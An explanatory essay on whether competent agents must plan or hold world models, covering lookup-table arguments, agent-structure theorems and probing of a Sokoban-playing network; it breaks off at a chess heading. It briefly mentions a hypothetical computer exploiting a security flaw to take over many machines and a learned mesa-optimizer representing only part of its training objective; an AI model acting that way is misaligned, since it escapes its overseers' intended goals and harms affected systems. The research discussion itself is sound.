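Akam and colleagues first checked whether planning brought more reward. In the original task, a planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also finds no benefit from planning in the original task. Animals are unlikely to persist with a demanding strategy that brings no extra reward, so Akam and colleagues simulated a version with larger differences between good and bad choices. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each screen had only one option. One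 screen had an 80% chance of reward and the other 20%, and the screens swapped these chances during the task. In this version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

These changes made the model-free learner's choices show the planner's pattern, even though it ignored transitions. The learner usually chose correctly when it had strong evidence for one option, and correct choices more often lead to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. On trials with those outcomes, it was therefore more likely to have already had a strong preference, and so to repeat its choice. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed this false sign of planning.

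A statistical correction can't deal with the second problem. Suppose the learner treats the last trial's result as part of its current situation. It then needs only four entries:

- reward on screen a: choose A;
- reward on screen b: choose B;
- no reward on screen a: choose B;
- no reward on screen b: choose A.

If the learner chooses A, lands on b by a rare transition and wins, the second entry makes it switch to B, as a planner would tend to. The other three cases also match the planner's column in the earlier table. This learner is a lookup table as small as the one on the ring, with the previous trial as its input. It acquires the entries by model-free learning, and they then work whichever screen is currently better.

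An experimenter can detect this imitation by analysing earlier trials, because the table's choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's depend on many. But Akam and colleagues built another learner that keeps a running estimate, based on all past results, of which screen is currently better, and uses a fixed rule to turn that estimate into a choice. Its choices looked very similar to the planner's even when the analysis included earlier trials, and it won about as often.

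Researchers could still tell the two learners apart by fitting a model of each to the data, because each model fitted its own learner's choices best. This method works only if the comparison includes the right models. If an animal uses a strategy that none of them describes, the experimenter might choose the planner model just because it is the closest one available.

Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence of planning in people who have been told how the task works. The objection is more serious for animals, which have to discover the rules over long training and so have plenty of opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

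Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Long training on many related problems adjusted the network's connections until its activity could carry out a second, faster kind of learning. With its connections frozen, the network still changed its choices in response to new results. In the two-step task it behaved like a planner, although nobody had given it a model of the task.

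This has at least two explanations. The network might have learned the transition probabilities and used them to evaluate each option, or, like Akam and colleagues' learner, it might have tracked which screen was better and learned which choice to make in each case. Either way, the frozen network has one fixed policy that takes the history of choices and results as input. So we can't tell whether the trained network has a model from its model-free training method or from its planner-like choices in this task.

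### Tasks that are harder to memorize

One response has been to change the transitions as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a newer version of the task in which the common and rare transitions sometimes swap. After a reversal, a reward on screen a is a reason to choose B, so the four-entry table gives the wrong answer. A planner that has detected the reversal can use the new probabilities.

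A lookup table would handle the reversed transitions if it had a second set of four entries for them, provided the animal could tell which set to use. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026), Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, including Akam and Costa, raise this concern about multi-step animal tasks in general, because long training lets animals learn to recognize the few possible arrangements and respond to each from habit. They also cite direct evidence that mice in a two-step task infer which arrangement they are in.

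Their alternative is a maze that varies too much for a mouse to gain much by repeating routes. It is a six-by-six grid of towers joined by removable walkways. On each trial a light marks a randomly chosen tower, and the mouse gets water for reaching it. A mouse could do quite well by heading towards the light, so the researchers searched about 170,000 random layouts for ones where the shortest route often leads away from the goal at first. Across the experiments they recorded 59,651 journeys.

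Eight mice learned four layouts in turn. In the last two, which came from this search, they chose the shortest route more often than expected by chance from the first day, even at junctions where heading straight for the goal would have been a mistake. The analysis counted only the first visit to each junction on a trial, so mice didn't get credit for correcting an error they had just made.

A fixed list of moves for each location can't explain this, because the right move depends on the goal. A successor table, which stores which places tend to follow which, might explain it, since moving the goal changes only where the reward is. When the researchers rearranged the walkways, the table's old entries would have become unreliable, but the mice had a whole session to learn new ones. Pereira and colleagues measured how strongly the shortest distance to the goal influenced each choice, and a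 mouse could get that information either by searching a map or from a successor table. A better test would be to block a familiar route and look at the mouse's choices at earlier junctions after it has discovered the block but before it has had time to explore again.

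## How large a table must be, and what wide competence implies

Pereira and colleagues kept their mice from relying on memorized routes by varying both the goal and the layout of the maze. A lookup table for the ring grows quickly under the same changes. Four entries are enough when the goal is always cell 0 and every passage is open. Now suppose the goal can be any of the five cells and a tester may close any one passage. This gives six layouts (the open ring and five with one closure), five goals, and four starting cells for each goal. A table that always gives the shortest route needs 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 entries.

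If the tester may close any set of passages, a ring of n cells has 2ⁿ layouts, because each of its n passages can be open or closed. The table then needs

2ⁿ × n × (n − 1)

entries, at one bit each.

| What can vary | Cells | Table entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell only | 5 | 4 | 4 bits |
| Goal, and at most one closed passage | 5 | 120 | 15 bytes |
| Goal, and any set of closed passages | 5 | 640 | 80 bytes |
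| Goal, and any set of closed passages | 20 | 4 × 10⁸ | 50 megabytes |
| Goal, and any set of closed passages | 50 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 345,000 terabytes |

Some of these entries are never needed, because closing two or more passages can cut the goal off from the starting cell. Only 280 of the 640 entries for five cells describe a situation in which a route exists. Even without the unneeded entries, a table for a ring of 50 cells would have about 10¹⁷ entries.

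The planner's program hardly grows with the size of the ring. It takes the layout, the goal and the current cell as inputs, and runs the same breadth-first search on every ring. The only part that depends on the size of the ring is the number of cells, which takes six bits to store for a ring of 50. The search takes longer on a bigger ring, but with 50 cells it never needs more than about 100 map lookups before a move. Avoiding those lookups with a table would require 345,000 terabytes of storage.

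On a five-cell ring, however, the table needs only 640 bits, while a search program might take 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits. At six cells the table needs 1,920 bits and becomes the longer of the two. Size therefore can't rule out a table on the five-cell ring, but it soon can as rings get larger.

Researchers in AI planning argued about this growth in the 1980s. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots should carry "universal plans", prepared in advance, which specify a reaction to every situation the robot could meet. The robot would then not have to stop and replan when something unexpected happened. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of facts the robot must consider. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million situations, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Schoppers defended the plans as caches of answers that a planner has already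 worked out.

A universal plan doesn't have to be a flat list, so the dispute depends partly on how far such plans can be compressed. With fifty yes-or-no facts and two actions, there are 2 to the power 2⁵⁰ possible rules for choosing an action, but fewer than 2ᴸ programs shorter than L bits. Nearly all the rules therefore need about 2⁵⁰ bits, however they are compressed. But the rules that anyone would want a robot to follow are not typical. The shortest-route rule for a ring of 50 cells fits into a short program because the program can use the ring's regular structure, though such a program is no longer a table.

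### Ruling out a table by its length

Alfred Harwood argued that no finite record of behaviour can rule out a lookup table, but he also worked out when a program is too short to be one. The test requires the program's length in bits and a record of inputs it has answered correctly.

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores something for every input and every output and searches through the list for a match. A table for m/2 inputs contains m items in total. To save space, it can store a short codeword for each item and use a separate routine to turn codewords back into inputs and outputs. If item i appears cᵢ times and its codeword has lᵢ bits, the length of the table is

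L = Σ cᵢ lᵢ

The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality states the limit exactly:

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

The shortest possible table uses up this whole allowance, so the sum equals 1. Minimizing L under this condition makes cᵢ proportional to 2^(−lᵢ). Since the counts add up to m, it follows that cᵢ = m × 2^(−lᵢ), and therefore lᵢ = log₂(m/cᵢ). Frequent items get short codewords, and an item that appears only once gets log₂ m bits. The minimum length is

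L_min = Σ cᵢ log₂(m/cᵢ)

A program shorter than this isn't a table of the kind Harwood defines. Harwood's example is a program of 10⁶ bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs differ, every item appears once and L_min is m log₂ m. This reaches 10⁶ when m is about 63,000, so about 31,500 correct answers are enough to exclude a table. The bound leaves out the decoding and searching routines, which would make a real table longer.

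The ring's table shows that the definition is too narrow. By Harwood's formula, a table with the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the outputs -, -, + and + needs at least 20 bits. But the ring's table takes only four bits, because it doesn't store the cell numbers. The current cell determines which position in the table the program reads.

A table addressed in this way uses space only for its outputs. Suppose a program of 10⁶ bits chooses between two equally common actions. Under Harwood's formula, about 53,500 correct choices would rule out a table. But an addressed table stores one bit per choice, so a tester would need a million correct choices to rule it out.

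Addressing works best when the inputs are consecutive numbers. If they are scattered, the program can use a hash function, which computes a table position from each input. A hash function that gives every tested input its own position takes about 1.44 bits per input to specify. With one more bit for the answer, a program of 10⁶ bits could hold about 410,000 choices. In the discussion of Harwood's argument, a commenter proposed counting only the distinct outputs, which any table must be able to produce. Harwood agreed that this would be the relevant limit for ruling out any use of a table in the program. However, this limit rules out almost nothing for an agent with two actions.

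Large programs can also store many answers. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, enough in principle to store the answers to 16 billion two-way choices. Performance on new inputs is often better evidence than a program's length of whether it relies on a lookup table. A table with no entry for a new input can only guess, so it would get 20 new two-way choices right about one time in a million. Testing new inputs doesn't help if the table covers every possible input, as it easily could for a ring of 20 cells.

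Excluding a table still leaves a wide range of programs. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, while a program that adds them is very short. But addition isn't search. On an open ring of any size, with the goal anywhere, this rule always takes a shortest route:

- work out (goal − current cell) modulo n;
- step up if the result is less than n/2, and down otherwise.

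The rule replaces n × (n − 1) entries without storing a map or comparing predicted outcomes. At the other extreme, a short program may be able to check an answer but have no way to find one except by searching through every possibility. Both kinds of program are short, so a tester who knows only that a program is too short to be a table can't tell whether it searches.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

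The *Agent-Structure Problem* is LessWrong's name for the wider question of whether systems that behave like agents must have the internal structure of an agent, usually one that includes search. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, raised it in 2019. He conjectures that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The last two possibilities allow for lookup tables.

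The last of these deals with an obvious trick, which is to write a very simple program that prints every possible table. Some of those tables would behave like agents, but someone would still have to pick out a good one, which might take an agent.

The ring shows why the conjecture is plausible for big tables and not for small ones. Of the 16 possible four-entry tables, one is correct, so random guessing would find it fairly soon. In the 640-entry table, 280 entries matter, and each has only one correct value. Filling in the table at random would get them all right less than once in 10⁸⁴ attempts, so a correct table of this size almost certainly came from a process that had information about the ring.

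That process need not have been a planner, since evolution or trial and error could also produce good entries. A commenter cited the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine in response to the same stimulus, and suggested that the search had taken place in its ancestors' environment. Garrabrant wanted the definition of agent-like architecture to be broad enough to include evolution. A broader definition makes the conjecture easier to satisfy but less informative. Garrabrant mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the claim both true and useful, but thought the attempt might clarify them.

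In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) hopes to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as, for example, the system gets larger.

Here, a "search process" is a component that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it, and it exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. It doesn't have to try every option in turn. A "world model" is a separate data structure that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The ring's planner fits this description well, because an engineer could replace its search routine without changing the map.

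Wentworth gives no credit for showing that a system behaves as if it had this structure. This rules out coherence theorems, which show that agents that satisfy certain conditions act as if they were maximizing a utility function. A solution must also work in environments with hidden facts and exponentially many states, so a proof about the ring wouldn't count.

In the comments, Alex Flint described an algorithm that would be hard to divide in this way. It starts with a plan and repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, in proportion to its score. Flint argued that this leads to the same plan as first settling on beliefs and then planning, but generally takes more computation. The program never stores an overall picture of the world. It still predicts what plans would lead to, so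 it is a planner, but it lacks the clean separation that Wentworth's definition requires. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such an algorithm has to keep modelling and planning apart.

Flint also imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a stored security flaw to take over many other machines. It has a large effect at a distance but no world model. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, replied that the computer steers the world only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for a new one.

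Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to turn the idea into something that mathematicians could prove or refute. Every candidate policy runs in every environment of some class and receives a score for its performance. Altair then discards the policies that score too low and those whose programs are too long. Three quantities change together:

- the policies run for longer and longer;
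- the required performance moves closer to the ideal;
- the maximum description length falls, though never below the length of a program that really is an agent.

Altair hopes that the policies left at the end have agent structure, meaning a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The length limit removes lookup tables, because a full table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. Ideally, one could calculate the minimum amount of agent structure a system must have from its size, running time and performance. Altair stresses that this isn't yet even a conjecture, since most of the terms lack definitions, and would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

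Altair's own example shows how the choice of environments could defeat the idea. In mazes without loops, a very short program that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end without planning. An equivalent program for the ring steps up until it hits a wall, then turns round and steps down until it hits another. It reaches the goal in every layout where a route exists, on a ring of any size, and only has to store its current direction.

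The program would score worse on a stricter measure of performance that counted moves. If the passage between cells 4 and 0 is closed, the program takes eight moves to get from cell 1 to the adjacent cell 0, counting the move that hits the wall. A program that always takes the shortest route has to check the layout for closed passages before it sets off, which is a simple form of planning.

But on open rings, even the strictest measure fails. The modulo rule takes a shortest route every time, however long it runs, and is shorter than a search program. It would pass all three of Altair's filters. Any theorem of this kind therefore needs a class of environments too varied for such a formula to exist. Altair says the class should be diverse for this reason, but how diverse it must be is still an open question.

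### Recovering a world model from choices

Nobody has proved that competent systems must search, but there are proofs about world models. An often cited one is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state. This is weaker than the common summary of the theorem, that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system.

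Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment of variables that affect one another. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't change any of the variables that determine its payoff. This covers classification and prediction, but not moving round a ring.
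- No single decision rule is best however the variables are distributed.
- The agent decides well after every "local" intervention, one that changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value (for example, by fixing it at 0). It also decides well under every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and the observer knows how the payoff depends on the variables.

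If the agent always makes the best decision, its decisions determine the complete causal model of every variable that affects the payoff, including which variables cause which. This holds for almost all such environments, except finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on the average payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decision, the observer recovers an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

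The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients for an infection. Treating a patient scores 1 if the patient is infected and -1 if not, and doing nothing scores 0. The doctor knows that 80% of people exposed to the infection catch it, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the doctor's decisions alone.

If everyone on a ward has been exposed, treating a patient gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The observer now adds people who are certainly not infected, so that only a share q of the ward has been exposed. The doctor knows q but can't tell the patients apart. Treating a patient now gains 0.6q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.625. If the observer sees the doctor start treating once q passes 0.625, the average gain from treating exposed people must be (1 − 0.625)/0.625 = 0.6,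 which means that 80% of them are infected.

The observer can repeat this for people who have not been exposed. A different infection rate would show that exposure affects infection. If the observer also intervenes on infection and finds no effect on exposure, that shows exposure is the cause. Data on how often the two occur together, collected without intervening, generally would not settle this, however much there was.

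Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem also holds when decisions affect the environment, as moves on the ring do, but they didn't prove it. Richens and colleagues cover moving agents by varying the goal instead of the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and its probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input.

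A goal here is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth n is the length of the longest list. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the error of this estimate is at most

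√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again involves finding a switch. Suppose the ring is slippery, so that a step up from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 3. An observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, both of which require it to try this step ten times, returning to cell 3 as needed. The first goal is met if the agent reaches cell 4 at most r times, and the second if it reaches cell 4 more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the goals.

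The agent can't influence how often it slips, so it does best by choosing the more likely goal. That is "more than 6" when r is 6, with a probability of 0.65, and "at most 7" when r is 7, with a probability of 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" as r goes from 6 to 7, which it would do only if the probability of a successful step were between about 64% and 74%. More attempts would narrow this range. An agent that makes mistakes may switch in slightly the wrong place, so the error bound depends on δ.

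With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one reveals P to within 0.065 at depth 1,001. If no step involves chance, as on the original ring, P is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero. But the original four-entry table doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it pursues only one goal.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent competent only at goals it can achieve in one step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

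To test the method on less reliable agents, they used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could always toss a coin between the two goals and so reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in.

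Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue against assuming competence across all goals. They prove that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect deterministic policy that ignores history does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. With ten attempts, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.7, their bound on the error is 0.06, while the formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0.22 at depth ten. However, their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it only checks an agent's knowledge of a transition that the tester already understands. Testing transitions separately suits the planner whose map wrongly showed a wall between cells 2 and 3. That planner handles many goals perfectly but fails at others, and a single score for its whole map would hide this.

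### Containing a model without using it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". They also state that the theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof only requires that an outside observer can calculate the model from the agent's choices.

Similarly, a patient reader could reconstruct much of the road map from a list of the best driving directions between every pair of towns, but a driver can follow those directions without looking at a map.

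On the slippery ring, the right first moves for the ten-attempt goals about stepping up from cell 3 are "more than r" when r is 0 to 6 and "at most r" when r is 7, 8 or 9. A table can store these answers in ten bits. Cifuentes shows that the agent can then move at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually make all ten attempts. The ring has 50 transition probabilities to estimate (five cells, two moves and five possible next cells), so a program with 500 stored bits and a coin would make optimal choices on all the ten-attempt goals that the proof uses. An observer could recover an approximate model of the ring from those choices, although the program only reads one bit for each goal and then tosses its coin to choose moves.

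This program would fail at most other goals, and the theorem as stated requires competence at all of them up to a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. For a ring with ten combinations of cell and move, the formula gives a number with more than 315,000 digits at depth two. No physical table could hold an answer for each. A program of ordinary size that could achieve all these goals would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, and a model of the ring is the obvious candidate. That is a good reason to expect such a program to plan, but it depends on the limit on size. The theorem sets no such limit, so a large enough table also satisfies it.

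Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a table is infeasible in any complex setting, and that a table faced with an unfamiliar input or a new type of goal can only interpolate between stored cases. They cite both theorems to support the view that a capable agent must model its environment. The argument is persuasive up to this point.

Adlam and colleagues also claim that a system which reliably picks the best action must contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, and must do this modelling "on the fly". This doesn't follow, because the modulo rule picks the best move on every open ring without predicting the outcome of either move. It relies on a regularity of rings that its programmer knew about. Whether complex environments contain enough regularities of this kind to make planning unnecessary is an empirical question.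 Adlam and colleagues accept that, outside quantum physics, the difference between modelling and merely mapping inputs to outputs is a matter of degree.

Trained systems can also encode a world model in numbers they use for another purpose. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts world models from Q-values, an agent's estimates of what each action is worth. In one experiment, an agent was trained to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to only four target positions. The researchers recovered an accurate model of how the arm moves and used it to train a new policy, which did nearly as well as possible on three tasks. Agents that performed better also tended to have more accurate models in their Q-values.

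The ring shows how this is possible. Suppose a program stores the value of each move for two goals, cell 0 and cell 1, with each step counting as −1. For the goal at cell 0, stepping down from cell 2 is worth −2. The move itself accounts for −1, so it must lead to a cell one step from cell 0, either cell 1 or cell 4. For the goal at cell 1, the same move is worth −1, so it must lead to cell 1. No two cells have the same pair of distances from cells 0 and 1, so the values for these two goals are enough to determine where every move leads.

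The program uses none of this when it acts. It compares two stored numbers and makes the move with the higher one.

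## Looking for search inside game-playing networks

A trained neural network could also contain a world model without using it to choose its moves. To find out whether it searches, researchers have to examine what it computes between receiving a position and choosing a move. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Four signs of search

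Four findings would together be good evidence that a network searches:

- it represents future states or plans;
- those representations cause its actions;
- it compares alternatives by their predicted outcomes;
- more computation improves its choices.

Researchers usually look for a plan with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. If the probe can predict where an agent will be in ten moves, the network has probably computed that position.

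But a probe can learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose an investigator trains a probe on the ring's lookup table to predict the next cell, using only the number of the current cell. A flexible enough probe would learn that 1 leads to 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 0, and would never be wrong, although the table contains nothing about where moves lead. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even then, a probe may read information that the network holds but doesn't use.

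Editing the activations tests whether the network uses the information. If an investigator replaced the ring planner's route from cell 2, "1, 0", with "3, 4, 0", the planner would step up instead of down. But overwriting the lookup table's entry for cell 2 would change its move too, so an edit close to the output can change the move even when there is no plan. An edit to a later step that changes the present move is better evidence of planning. For example, if the investigator marked the way from cell 1 to cell 0 as blocked during the planner's search from cell 2, its first move would change from - to +. Large edits can also disrupt a network in general, so researchers compare them with random edits of the same size.

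Comparison of alternatives is the hardest of the four to test. Many game-playing networks score every action and take the one with the highest score, but so does the ring program with stored values, which predicts nothing. Researchers need to find at least two candidate plans inside the network and show that its choice depends on where those plans lead.

An experimenter can test the effect of more computation by giving the network extra time before it has to act. A lookup table doesn't benefit from this. But a network that doesn't search might still benefit, because it may need several steps to process a large board, and a real search stops benefiting once it has finished.

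### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, a player walks round a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play levels with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the networks had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

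The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours, with the same weights for every square. Most later work examines DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". The memory carries over from one move to the next.

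Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, testing whether the networks generalized to new levels, learned from little data and made use of extra thinking time. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the next best design. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels. The gap for a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick was 33.5 points.

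Trained DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they were made to wait for up to ten steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory gained nothing from waiting. All these results are what one would expect from a planner, but a large collection of good rules of thumb might produce them too.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC(3,3) they had trained in a similar way. They guessed that a plan would consist of two labels for every square. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can be "never".

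Their simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, but predicted both labels far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn on the board, the labels usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

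To test whether these plans cause the network's moves, the researchers made 400 levels that each offer a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the routes lead the agent to the boxes, and in the other 200 they are routes for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for a suitable direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

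| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, and results varied widely between patterns, so a success rate means little without a comparison with random patterns. The edits gave a direction for only one square, and the network had to fill in the rest of the long route, so they are better evidence of a plan than edits that directly set the next move.

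Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from individual examples. In some levels, the labels first trace a tempting route that turns out to be blocked, then a longer one that works. The effect of extra time is clearer. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting around when probes could read its plans well. That fits the idea that it uses the plans to think, although many abilities improve together during training.

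### Why some edits fail

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used their own DRC(3,3) network for a harder test. It has 1.29 million weights, or about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. A list of solutions to its 900,000 training levels would need about 54 million bits, assuming 30 moves per level and two bits per move. The network therefore couldn't store this list uncompressed, and the list wouldn't help with new levels anyway.

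They used ordinary levels from the hardest set instead of specially made ones. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

Edits based on this probe redirected a box as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures occurred when the new direction would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. One would expect some of the failures from a planner that predicts where a push leads, but a learned rule against pushing boxes into corners would have the same effect.

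The probe for the agent's own directions had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% when any alternative counted as a success. Taken alone, these results suggest that the network stores this information but barely uses it. However, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route in over 90% of their levels.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations for the low scores. One is that the probes gave weight to numbers that only correlate with the plan. When the researchers identified the numbers that hold the plan and edited those directly, success rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for agent moves and from 82.5% to 86.3% for box moves. The other is that the agent's planned path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the tests also included times when it was. In Bush and colleagues'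 levels the agent was walking towards the boxes, which may be why their edits worked so well.

The highest score in the 2025 paper was 99.7%, for edits to numbers that hold only the next move. We learn little about planning from these edits, which are like overwriting an entry in the ring's table.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels the network solved only with these extra steps, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The network also gained thinking time on its own by walking in a circle before touching a box. Its plan was usually worse than average when it began to circle, and improved faster than usual while it circled. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

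### How the plan grows

The 2025 paper explains much of how the network builds its plan. DRC(3,3) stores 96 numbers for each square across its three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected each one and found that 59 represent parts of paths. One of these is high at squares from which the network will push a box to the right. When the researchers repeatedly erased what these 59 had carried over from earlier, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

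The network builds a path in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. It marks squares next to boxes and targets with possible directions.
2. The weights connecting neighbouring squares extend these marks, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights add turns, so a path tends to go straight on where it can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can form.
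4. Where paths lead in different directions from the same square, their marks suppress each other and the strongest survives.

The ring shows how a procedure like this can find the shortest route without measuring distances. Suppose each cell has one mark for "up" and one for "down", and marks spread backwards from cell 0 by one cell per tick. On the first tick, "down" appears in cell 1 and "up" in cell 4. On the second, "down" reaches cell 2 and "up" reaches cell 3. The "up" mark would reach cell 2 on the third tick, but "down" is already there and suppresses it, so the agent steps down. If the passage between cells 0 and 1 is closed, no "down" mark starts, and "up" reaches cell 2 with nothing to suppress it.

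The weights that spread the marks encode which square a move leads to, so they contain part of a world model. The ring planner's map has a separate entry for each cell and move, whereas the network applies the same few weights at every square.

The fourth stage is evidence that the network compares alternatives. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between "down" and "right", both paths stayed active.

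In 2024 they had tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search, because they found neither multiple plans at once nor a value for each plan. The later work found competing plans, but still no score that covers a whole plan and accounts for its length, although training had penalized every step. The network tends to choose short paths because they usually connect a box to a target first. The lack of a score shouldn't disqualify this process as search, because the ring's breadth-first search doesn't score routes either and takes the first one that reaches cell 0.

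Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. This seems reasonable, but the network represents only part of the objective it was trained on. The marks represent the goal of reaching targets, while the preference for short routes is a side effect of how the marks spread.

The procedure can also work on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones the network trained on. The network solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times larger, which stabilizes longer paths. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately. However, in the 2024 tests on long zigzag levels, an adapted version of the network solved every size up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how much extra time it had.

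### Looking ahead in chess

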